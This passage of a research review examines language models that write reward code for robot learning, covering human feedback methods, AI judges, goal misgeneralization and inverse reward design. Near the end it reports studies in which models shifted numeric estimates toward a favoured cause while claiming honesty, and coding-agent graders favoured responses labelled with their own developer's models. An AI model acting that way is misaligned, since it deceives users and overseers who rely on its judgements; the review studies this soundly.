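where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face. A hand in the air 5 centimetres behind that point scores about 0.77. A palm flat on the box but 20 centimetres to the side scores about 0.36. So two hands hovering near the centre score higher than two hands pushing at shoulder width. A judge that trusts this number could report good contact where there is none, although the images might correct it.

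The drawer example from Zeng and colleagues is a real case of this risk, since the model that misjudged how far the drawers were open had also written the reward code. The racing experiments show how common one idea can become among candidates from the same model. Ma and colleagues found that 55% of 200 generated reward functions rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the track, under the heading of following the best path, although racing drivers normally use the full width. A judge that compares the resulting agents might still favour those that take better lines, so an idea common in the code won't necessarily affect the judge's choices.

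Neither study measured how often the judge accepts the writing model's misreadings. The comparison with human players comes closest, but a judge could agree with people on 74% of pairs and still be wrong on every pair that depends on one misunderstood word. A better test would use instructions whose intended meaning is known, find the ones the writing model misreads, and count how many of the resulting policies the judge approves.

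Until someone runs that test, a few easy precautions are worth taking. If a success measure exists, the search should use it alongside the judge, which would have ruled out the basketball policies that had perfect alignment but made no baskets. The final judge should come from a different company and see only the instruction and the video, not the subtasks or the reward code. A person should also compare some pairs of rollouts, including the eventual winner, before relying on the judge for the rest.

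Having the judge describe a rollout before it sees the instruction would also help. The person who wrote the instruction learns much more from "The arm lays the mug on its side on the shelf" than from a score of 5 out of 5.

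## Correcting the reward with human feedback

A person who sees the robot arm lay the mug on its side knows what is wrong, but still has to get the correction into the reward code. They can step in at several points, and some take more effort than others.

| When the person steps in | What they supply | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model writes | A reward function of their own, or a list of what matters | Some skill, but no waiting |
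| When choosing among candidates | Choices between videos | Training every candidate, then many comparisons |
| After watching a rollout | A comment in plain words | One training run per comment |
| In the code | A changed weight or line | The ability to read code, then one training run |

For most of these forms of feedback, training the agent again takes longer than giving the feedback. Writing a comment takes a minute, but training on the revised code can take hours or days.

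### Comments on a video

In Text2Reward, a person comments after each round of training. Xie and colleagues tested this on Stack Cube, in which an arm has to pick up a cube, place it on another, let go and leave it still. They gave two rounds of feedback to each of six reward functions, three written with a solved example in the prompt and three without. The person commenting could see only the video and the learning curve, not the code.

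Feedback raised success from zero to nearly 100% for the code written with an example. The code written without one was worse to begin with, and feedback improved it less. One possible reason is that if the arm never grasps the cube, the viewer can't comment on how it stacks. Xie and colleagues suggest having the model write the stages of the task first and then fill in the detailed terms, but they didn't test this.

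As with the Ant, the "users" were the researchers. They followed the rule against looking at the code, but they knew how reward functions usually fail, and someone without that knowledge might write less useful comments. They also didn't test revisions made without a comment. Another attempt can help a little by itself, as it did in the DoorKey grid world, but probably not enough to explain a rise from zero to nearly 100%.

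### The slower runner that people preferred

Ma and colleagues, who developed Eureka, used comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. They kept Eureka's procedure but had the model write one reward function per round instead of 16, and gave it a person's comment instead of the automatic summary of training statistics. They kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would require no technical knowledge.

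Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best reward function. The students had varying experience with reinforcement learning and were not involved in the research. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable, the qualities requested in the comments.

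Eureka's fitness function for this task measured only speed, so the students preferred the runner with the lower score. All 20 students judged the same two videos, so their vote compares only two policies and is weak evidence of how often comments produce a better one. Nobody reported how often each humanoid fell, so "safer" describes only how the gait looks.

### Starting from a person's own code

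People can also contribute before the model writes anything. For several of the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first round with the benchmark's human-written reward, after removing unneeded variables from the code and listing each reward term separately. An agent trained on this reward, and the model then revised the reward.

The resulting reward beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task tested, even where the human reward was poor. If these runs kept the usual five rounds, they also trained fewer candidates (at most 65, compared with 80), because the first round needed only one.

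Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. This fits the first Hungry-Thirsty study, where people often ranked the situations sensibly but chose poor numbers. But a human reward function also has a structure, a set of weights and sometimes stages, any of which could have helped the model. A direct test would be to give the model only the list of variables in the human code and compare the results.

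### Picking the best and worst of six

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) searches for a reward function without using a fitness function. (This is not the Yu who wrote Language to Rewards.) The model writes six reward functions, an agent trains on each, and a person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the reward functions for those two videos, the values of their terms during training, and a description of how the winning code has changed from round to round. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

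The number of comparisons for K candidates and N rounds is

2N(K − 1) − 1

Finding the best of six candidates takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall winner adds four, for a total of 49. With Eureka's 16 candidates per round, the total would be 149. Comparing every pair in each round would take 75 comparisons with six candidates and 600 with 16.

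Yu and colleagues first had a program make the choices based on the benchmark's own score. On nine simulated tasks, ICPL did about as well as a version of Eureka that was given the scores. Older preference-learning methods, which train a neural network to predict which of two runs a person would prefer, did worse on the seven harder tasks even with 15,000 comparisons. However, each published score is the best of five complete experiments, so each ICPL result used 245 comparisons in total. Picking the best experiment also required the benchmark's score.

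Five volunteers then made the choices on five of the tasks. For the first column of scores below, the model wrote the same number of reward functions without feedback. Higher scores are better, including for the quadcopter, whose scores are negative.

| Task | No feedback | Choices by a program | Choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
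| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

People's choices helped less than the program's on four of the five tasks. Their choices made almost no difference on the Humanoid and the Allegro Hand, and Yu and colleagues count only three of the five tasks as improved. This is a hard test for people because the score is calculated with a formula, and volunteers have to guess what it measures from a video.

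The value of human feedback is easier to see in a task that has no formula for success. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". Most often, the humanoid left the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer passed over these results and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from 180 reward functions written without feedback.

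A fitness function that measured height would have rejected the first-round winner, but the volunteer could see that the movement was right and might lead to height later. Although this is only one success from a task with two volunteers, it is a good reason to choose early candidates by how they move as well as by how far they get.

Picking the worst candidate may not be worth the effort. Two of the simulated tests gave the model neither the history of past winners nor their differences, and only one of them included the worst reward function. Leaving it out improved results on four of the seven harder tasks and worsened them on three, with a large drop on the cabinet task. Skipping this choice would reduce the number of comparisons the person makes from 49 to 29.

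### A panel of evaluators

REvolve is built around human judgement and did best of the six methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View*. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) tests the method in simulation on driving a car, running with a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in each of seven generations, either by changing one term of an earlier function or by combining the best terms of two.

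In each generation, ten people each watch 20 pairs of 30-to-40-second clips and choose the better clip in each pair or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what the agent did well and what it should improve, and the model gets this feedback when it revises the code. The Elo rating system converts the choices into fitness scores. It assumes the same win probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Every policy in the final comparison starts at 1500, and a win raises its rating by more if its opponent was rated higher.

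Hazra and colleagues also ran two versions each of REvolve and Eureka, one with human feedback and one with a hand-written fitness function and automatic training statistics. New evaluators then compared the best policies. The table shows the chance that an evaluator prefers the version with human feedback, calculated from the published ratings.

| Task | REvolve | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 57% | 62% |
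| Humanoid | 60% | 67% |
| Door | 60% | 61% |

All six comparisons favour human feedback, though none by a wide margin. The ratings start equal and take many comparisons to spread apart, so the real differences may be larger. The versions with human feedback also scored higher on the hand-written fitness functions, which makes it less likely that the evaluators simply favoured policies that looked good on video. But Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds. People also both chose the winners and commented on them, so we can't tell whether the choices or the comments helped.

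The tick boxes make comments easy to collect, but an evaluator can't report a fault that has no box. If the boxes for the mug task covered speed, smoothness and dropping, an evaluator couldn't report that the mug was on its side.

Seven generations require 1,400 comparisons for one task, or about 14 hours of watching if the two clips in each comparison play side by side. Training one generation on 16 graphics processors took about 24 hours for the humanoid or the hand and 50 for the car. The car therefore needed about two weeks of training, and a panel of evaluators had to be available every two days.

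### Checking reward code against a person's ranking

People can also rank a set of recordings once and use that ranking to check any number of reward functions. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which the Gran Turismo team used as a filter, measures how well a reward function agrees with the ranking. Two studies tested whether the coefficient helps people design reward functions.

In the first, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and asked which better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recordings. The participants sometimes saw only the reward functions and recordings, sometimes also the coefficient, and sometimes both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings.

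| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reward function chosen | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The paper describes this as 41% better selection and a workload lower by a factor of 1.5. Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than chance, although three chose correctly every time.

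The improvement partly follows from the design. The study used the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, both to produce the "expert" ranking and to judge which reward function was better. Participants could probably have done well just by picking the reward function with the higher coefficient, which a program could have done. The study also didn't count the time needed to rank the recordings. It still gives good evidence that people find it hard to predict behaviour by reading a reward function, even one with only two yes-or-no variables.

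The second study is closer to real design work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of videos. The participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, they all saw the total reward for both videos in each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

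Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. Workload was 30% lower with the coefficient. Both groups could see which landing their weights favoured in each pair, so the benefit seems to come from having a single number to improve.

The sample is very small. The group without the coefficient had a standard error of 0.20, the largest possible for five people with an average of 0.20. So one participant's weights must have worked almost every time and the other four's almost never. If one more participant had succeeded as often, the group's average would have doubled.

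Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models directly on the preferences, using the loss

1 − average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two recordings, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between G₁ and G₂. Suppose someone clicks the wrong recording and the reward model scores the other 10 points higher. The usual loss for preference learning is then about 10 and keeps growing with the gap, while the new loss can't exceed 2, so a few wrong clicks distort the learned reward less. In Lunar Lander and two other simulated tasks, the new loss did as well as the usual one or better. In principle, it could also be used to fit the weights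 in reward code, which would keep the terms readable.

### Where human feedback runs out

People can correct only the faults they can see in the recordings they review. Muslimani and colleagues warn that recordings from one part of a task can hide a fault in another, so they chose recordings with clearly different behaviour. In the driving test, evaluators rated REvolve's car almost as highly as a human driver, at 1575 to 1586. Hazra and colleagues then trained new agents with the same reward function in heavier traffic. These agents lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the car's vision system missed oncoming cars, so the reward function may not be to blame. Whatever the cause, evaluators could not have seen the problem in the original clips.

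Some tasks are very hard to judge from video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was following them.

The model that made the mistake also has to interpret the correction, which can be as ambiguous as the original instruction. This happened with the Ant. If someone writes that the mug "looks unstable", the model might penalise movement of the arm when the person meant that the mug was leaning. A choice between videos gives the model even less information, because it has to guess why one was better. Editing the weights directly in the code avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to interpret the change. But people can choose weights badly, as four of the five Lunar Lander participants who worked without the coefficient did.

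### A workable order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no training.

1. Before the model writes anything, list the variables that the reward should depend on. If an older reward function exists, give that to the model too, even if it works badly.
2. Collect about a dozen recordings that differ clearly and rank them by hand. For the mug, they should include one standing on the shelf, one lying on its side, one dropped, and an arm that hovers without letting go. Partly trained agents can supply some of these, and a person guiding the arm can supply the rest.
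3. Calculate the discounted total reward of each recording under every draft. Reject any draft that ranks the mug on its side level with or above the upright one.
4. Train a handful of the remaining drafts, perhaps three to six, and watch them all. In the early rounds, prefer the one that moves in the right way, even if it doesn't finish the task.
5. Write a comment that says both what happened and what should happen, such as "The mug ends up on its side. It should stand on its base." Ask the model which term it will change and why, then run the new code on the ranked recordings before training on it.
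6. Add a recording of each new failure to the ranked set, so that later revisions can't bring the failure back unnoticed.
7. Test the final policy from starting positions that nobody has watched yet. Then show its video and the previous version's, in random order, to someone who hasn't followed the work but has read the instruction.

The ranking in step 2 takes the most thought, but the person does it only once, and every later revision can use it. Step 4 takes the most resources, so a team that can run only one round of training should spend more time on the recordings.

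## Whose goal the trained policy pursues

A robot arm may lay a mug on its side because the language model that wrote its reward function treated any position as acceptable. One could argue that the arm then pursues the language model's goal instead of the person's.

1. The language model interprets the instruction and writes reward code that expresses its interpretation.
2. Training on the code produces a policy that does what the code rewards.
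3. Wherever the model's interpretation differs from the person's, the policy therefore follows the model's.

Step 3 follows from the other two steps, but either of those can fail. If one does, the policy may pursue what the person wanted, or something nobody wanted.

### A test for "pursues"

Researchers can test two interpretations of a policy's goal by putting the policy in a situation where the two call for different actions and observing what it does. Such a test is useful because nobody can read the goal directly from the policy.

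If every mug starts upright, an arm that lifts it and sets it down satisfies both "upright" and "any position". A tester can distinguish the two goals by starting the mug on its side, when standing it up takes a few extra seconds. An arm that pursues "upright" turns the mug, while one that pursues "any position" puts it down on its side because that's quicker. The tester also has to check that the arm can turn a mug, because an arm that can't will leave it on its side whichever goal it pursues.

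On this definition, the policy doesn't have to represent the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) covers the case where a designer has the preferences and the agent maximizes the reward. In that case, a reward function captures the designer's goal if it ranks policies as the designer would.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the test into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a recorded run τ:

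p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a policy that has not been optimised towards a goal. η is the prior probability of each R or d. If the first total is larger, the run counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested this calculation in a grid world with a goal square. One policy kept going to the old square after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorised its moves and got stuck when its starting point changed, and its probability of being goal-directed was 7%. The calculation can therefore distinguish a policy with the wrong goal from one with no goal, but the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

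Counting successes can mislead about which goal an agent pursues. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come only from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

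A test can also distinguish only between goals that its designers thought to separate. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be trying to move right or trying to reach the wall there. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the training system that predicts future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the two parts of the same system had learned different goals.

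### Does the code carry the model's interpretation?

The reward code can fail to express what the language model intended. For example, Eureka's angular velocity penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. A policy that exploits such a mistake pursues a goal that neither the person nor the language model intended.

Selecting among draft reward functions can also remove the model's interpretation of the task. If the fitness function penalises a misreading, selection usually removes it unless every draft shares it. If the fitness function can't detect the misreading, it will be as common among the winners as among the drafts, or more common if the misread task is easier to learn.

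The person who writes the fitness function and the language model that writes the reward function can each determine different parts of the policy's behaviour. If the fitness function checks that a mug is on the shelf but not which way up it is, the person determines where the mug goes, and the language model's reward function may determine its orientation.

The fitness function and the instruction may come from different people. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues maximise F(A(R)), where F is a fitness function from the benchmark's designers and A(R) is the policy trained on reward code R. The language model receives the instruction, but F(A(R)) doesn't include it. Lee and colleagues maximise S(L(E, R), I), where L is the learning algorithm, E is the environment and S scores behaviour against the instruction I. This objective includes the instruction, but GPT-5 does the scoring during the search,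 so the standard is GPT-5's interpretation of the instruction.

Potential-based shaping is another way to limit the model's influence. If a person writes the reward for success and the model writes only the potential, the model's misreading of the task can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. However, if the person's reward is 1 for any mug on the shelf, the best policy need not place the mug upright.

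### Does the policy aim at its reward?

Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained policy, which would seem to undermine step 2. His argument concerns methods such as PPO, whose updates have roughly the form

change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and A (no longer the learning algorithm) measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The reward affects the update only through A. The policy usually doesn't observe the reward, which no longer needs to be calculated once training ends. Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever led to it, which gives the policy no particular reason to seek reward for its own sake.

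Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the shelf is always on the left, rewarding the arm for putting mugs on the shelf also rewards it for carrying mugs to the left.

*Two notions of a goal* discusses Turner's claim and distinguishes a goal as a target state from a goal as a success metric. Training uses reward code as a success metric to judge what the policy has done. The policy steers towards a target state, which can differ from what the reward code rewards.

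*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Language to Rewards aims at its reward, although it has no trained policy. Its planner uses the reward function while the robot runs, so changing the function immediately changes what the robot does.

Turner has since conceded that language models may be different, because they already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. That exception probably doesn't matter for the controllers here, which mostly learn from simulator variables and have never trained on text about reward.

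Turner's claim weakens the argument less than it first seems to. The argument depends only on whether the arm behaves as the code rewards, including in situations that training didn't cover, and not on whether the arm has the reward number as its goal.

### Learning a different goal from the right reward

The CoinRun result is a more serious problem for step 2. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. The agent still learned to run to the right, because in training that always led to the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in new situations the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specifies.

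An agent can also learn to pursue a substitute goal that is an imperfect guide to the reward. In the Keys and Chests maze, the agent needs keys to open chests but is rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, even though half were useless. If the reward code had included a bonus for each key, the agent might have behaved the same way because the code rewarded it. Someone who sees a robot arm grasp things unnecessarily should therefore first check whether the code rewards grasping.

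A little variety in training can help a lot. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins in the rest of it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the difference. If the shelf is on the right in only 1% of training runs, an arm that always carries mugs to the left can still get 99% of the maximum reward. The paper proposes choosing the policy π that minimises its worst regret:

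min over π of max over situations M of [V*(M) − V_π(M)]

V*(M) is the best achievable return in situation M, and V_π(M) is the policy's expected return there. The arm that always goes left has a large regret whenever the shelf is on the right, even if that rarely happens. The paper proves that approximately solving this version of the problem protects against goal misgeneralization.

This remedy calculates regret using whatever reward function it is given. If the language model based that function on a misreading, a better training method makes the policy follow the misreading more closely. Fixing goal misgeneralization therefore makes step 2 more reliable and strengthens the original argument.

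### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents learn when their training goal changes. They used PPO to train 108 agents to navigate mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents to reach another object. To test each agent, they presented all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

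They then gave each object an Elo rating for each agent, much as REvolve does for policies. Ratings fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although their rewards in training had never depended on choosing between two objects. This is good evidence that the question of which goal a policy pursues can have a meaningful answer.

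What the agents pursued depended on more than the latest reward. They kept some of their preference for the first object's colour and shape after training on the second, even when the objects had nothing in common. The reward didn't determine which feature mattered more, either in this study or in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Shape usually mattered more in this study, but colour did in the maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

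Leftover goals could matter for systems that revise reward code. Lee and colleagues' system can start each round from the previous round's best policy to save computation. If the first version of the code rewarded mugs lying on their sides, the robot arm might keep some of that preference after a revision fixes the code. Retraining from scratch on the final code avoids this but takes longer. Brown and Young's mazes are very simple, so the effect may not be equally strong in a robot arm.

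### Treating reward code as evidence

In the argument so far, the robot treats its reward code as the definition of its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes that the robot instead treat the code as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer never considered lava, the absence of a penalty for lava gives the robot almost no information about whether the designer minds it.

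The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour the designer wants:

P(code | wish, M) ∝ exp(β · V(code, wish, M))

M is the situation the designer had in mind. V is the average value, according to the wish, of what a robot following the code does in M. β sets how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. Bayes' rule then reverses the question:

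P(wish | code, M) ∝ P(wish) · exp(β · V(code, wish, M)) / Z(wish)

Z(wish) sums the exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written. In the original paper, every reward function is a weighted sum of features, and the method infers the weights.

Suppose the person is equally likely to want the mug upright or to accept it in any position, and the designer could have written code for either goal. Suppose also that β is 5 and that a mug is worth 1 if it satisfies the person's wish and 0 otherwise. The designer writes the code for any position.

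| Mugs the designer had in mind | Value of this code if the wish is "upright" | Probability that the wish is "upright" |
|---|---|---|
| All start upright | 1 | 50% |
| Half start on their sides | 0.5 | 13% |

In the first row, both versions of the code lead to upright mugs, so choosing one over the other is no evidence of whether the designer wanted upright mugs. In the second row, a designer who wanted upright mugs would probably have written the other version.

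A robot can then plan for the worst case among the likely wishes. It would stand the mug up, because an upright mug satisfies both wishes. The researchers tested worst-case planning in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and a target but not lava, which made up 5% of the test map. Robots that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted avoided the lava much more often than robots that took it literally. The drawback is excessive caution, since the same robot would also avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold.

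### When the designer is a language model

The method assumes that the designer knows the true reward, at least implicitly, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it. A language model knows only the instruction. Working backwards from its code therefore reveals the model's interpretation, and the robot needs another step to get from there to the person's wish:

P(code | wish) = Σ P(code | interpretation) · P(interpretation | wish), summed over interpretations

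Suppose the model interprets the instruction as "any position" in 30% of the cases where the person wants the mug upright, and never makes the opposite mistake. The 13% in the table becomes 29%, so the code is weaker evidence of what the person wants than if the person had written it.

Extra drafts don't help much if they share the same misreading. Suppose the model writes 16 reward functions and all of them accept the mug in any position. If misreadings were independent across drafts, the probability that the person wants the mug upright would fall below one in a million. If the model interprets the instruction once and uses that interpretation in every draft, the probability is still 23%. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes independent errors and leaves systematic ones to future work, so applying its method unchanged to a batch of drafts from a language model could make a robot far too confident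 about what the person wants.

It's also hard to know which situations a language model took into account when it wrote a reward function. A human designer can remember testing the robot on grass and dirt, but a model writes its first draft from only a description of the environment. Any list of situations it gives afterwards may not match what influenced the code.

A language model can quickly write many reward functions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines these functions as evidence of what the designers want. Someone could similarly ask a model for reward code for a room where the mugs start upright and a room where they start on their sides. If only the code for the second room rewards turning the mugs, the code for the first probably omits orientation because the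 mugs there are already upright. The comparison doesn't help if the model misinterprets the instruction for both rooms.

### People misstate their wishes too

These problems may not be specific to language models, since people also write reward functions that miss what they want. Just over half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a reward function that failed to encode a very simple task. In Lee and colleagues' package task, the benchmark's human-written reward also led to the wrong behaviour. A person who hires an engineer to write a reward function also depends on someone else's interpretation of what they want.

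This objection holds for individual reward functions, and there is no good evidence that people misread instructions less often than language models do. But an engineer who writes a reward for their own use knows what they want and can often recognise a bad result, while a language model needs somebody else to tell it what they want and whether the result is bad.

Errors can also spread differently when teams share a model. Suppose one engineer on each of 100 teams writes a reward function for the instruction "open the drawer", and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. On average, 10 teams get the wrong behaviour, and they may notice the problem when they compare results with the others. If all 100 teams instead use one model, and there's a 10% chance that it always misreads the instruction and a 90% chance that it never does, the average is still 10, but there's a 10% chance that every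 team gets the same wrong behaviour. If the model also judges the results, it may approve that behaviour for every team.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the training of language models themselves. When an AI judge replaces human raters, the reward has the same blind spots as the judge. Engineers share blind spots too, because they learn from the same examples and copy each other's code. A shared error in a model also has an advantage, because fixing the model or its prompt can correct the error for everyone.

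### In what sense a model has an interpretation

A model's interpretation of an instruction can mean a consistent pattern in its responses to that instruction. This doesn't require the model to have experiences, wishes or any stake in where the mug goes. If a model's plan includes the word "upright", its code rewards upright mugs, and it picks the upright mug from two pictures, it can reasonably be said to interpret the instruction as a request for an upright mug. If its plan and choice of picture fit that interpretation but its code doesn't, the code probably contains an error.

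A model's drafts sometimes reflect different interpretations of the same task. Of 16 drafts, nine might reward only upright mugs and the other seven might reward mugs in any position. It would then be more accurate to say that the model gives the first interpretation 56% of the time than to call it the model's interpretation. The search selects which version the policy learns from.

A model's interpretation of what someone wants is also different from its own preferences. A model could prefer one outcome, correctly understand that the person wants another, and write code for the outcome the person wants. It would be more worrying if the model's preferences affected the code without the person knowing. That seems unlikely to matter when the task involves mugs, but it could matter when reward code determines which patients get a phone call.

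### An experiment that would help decide

A direct test would keep the instruction fixed and separately vary what the person wants and which language model writes the reward code. Suppose everyone gives the instruction "put the mug on the shelf", but half want the mug on its base and half want it on its rim to keep dust out. The researchers would first need to check that the models interpret the instruction differently. If every model's code rewards placing the mug on its base, they would need to choose another instruction.

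1. In a separate conversation, show each model pictures of both results and ask which one the instruction calls for.
2. Have four models write ten reward functions each, and train three policies on each function. This makes 120 policies.
3. Score a recording of each result with every reward function, to see which result the code favours.
4. Test every policy on mugs that start on their base, rim or side, and confirm that it can place a mug both ways.
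5. Let people influence the result. Some supply a fitness function that selects among the 120 policies. Others write one comment on each reward function, after which the model revises the code and new policies train on it.

Before step 5, the model receives the same words whatever the person wants, so the person's wish can't affect anything. Those 120 policies therefore reflect the model's influence alone. The comparison afterwards shows how much influence people gain from a fitness function or a comment.

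The table shows how often the policies would place the mug on its base under three possible outcomes.

| Person wants | Model's interpretation | Person's wish decides | Model's interpretation decides | Training conditions decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Often | Often | Same in all rows |
| Base | Rim | Often | Rarely | Same in all rows |
| Rim | Base | Rarely | Often | Same in all rows |
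| Rim | Rim | Rarely | Rarely | Same in all rows |

Real results would probably be mixed, and steps 1, 3 and 4 would help explain them. If a model picks the picture of the mug on its base but writes code that favours the rim, the code doesn't match the model's interpretation. If the code favours the base but the policy puts the mug on its rim, the problem arose in training. Varying where the mugs start during training would show whether goal misgeneralization is the cause.

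Collecting one comment on each of the 40 reward functions from a person with each wish, then training three new policies per revision, would take 240 more training runs, which is feasible for a simple simulated arm. The researchers should repeat the experiment with several instructions, since a result from a single instruction about a mug could depend on one word in it.

### How close existing studies come

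Several studies cover parts of this design. Kwon and colleagues trained agents on different users' objectives, but they told the language model each objective. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) similarly gives a language model each user's definition of a value and has it judge whether an agent's behaviour fits. In MLREF, Liu and colleagues varied which language model wrote the reward function, but they measured success rather than which interpretation the policy followed.

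Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the choice of underlying language model still has an influence when everything else stays the same. They studied reward models, which are neural networks that score text, rather than reward code. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. One built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower than those built on Gemma. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

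*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own values affect its answers when the user wants unbiased ones. In one test, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it lowering its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly claiming to be honest.

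Another of their tests is closer to judging policies. Coding agents graded text responses that all came from one language model but had labels naming different models. All the agents gave higher scores to responses labelled with the names of more capable models. Claude Code also favoured responses labelled with Anthropic models over those labelled with OpenAI models, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

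These results show that a model's preferences can affect its numerical judgements without the user being told. They don't show that the same thing happens in reward code, and Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small. But their method would be easy to adapt to reward code, and the test wouldn't require training any policies. Researchers could ask a model to write reward code for a robot that delivers supplies to two clinics, telling it that the company that made it runs one of them, then swap the clinics' names and ask again. If the weights consistently favour the company's clinic, the model's preference has affected the code.
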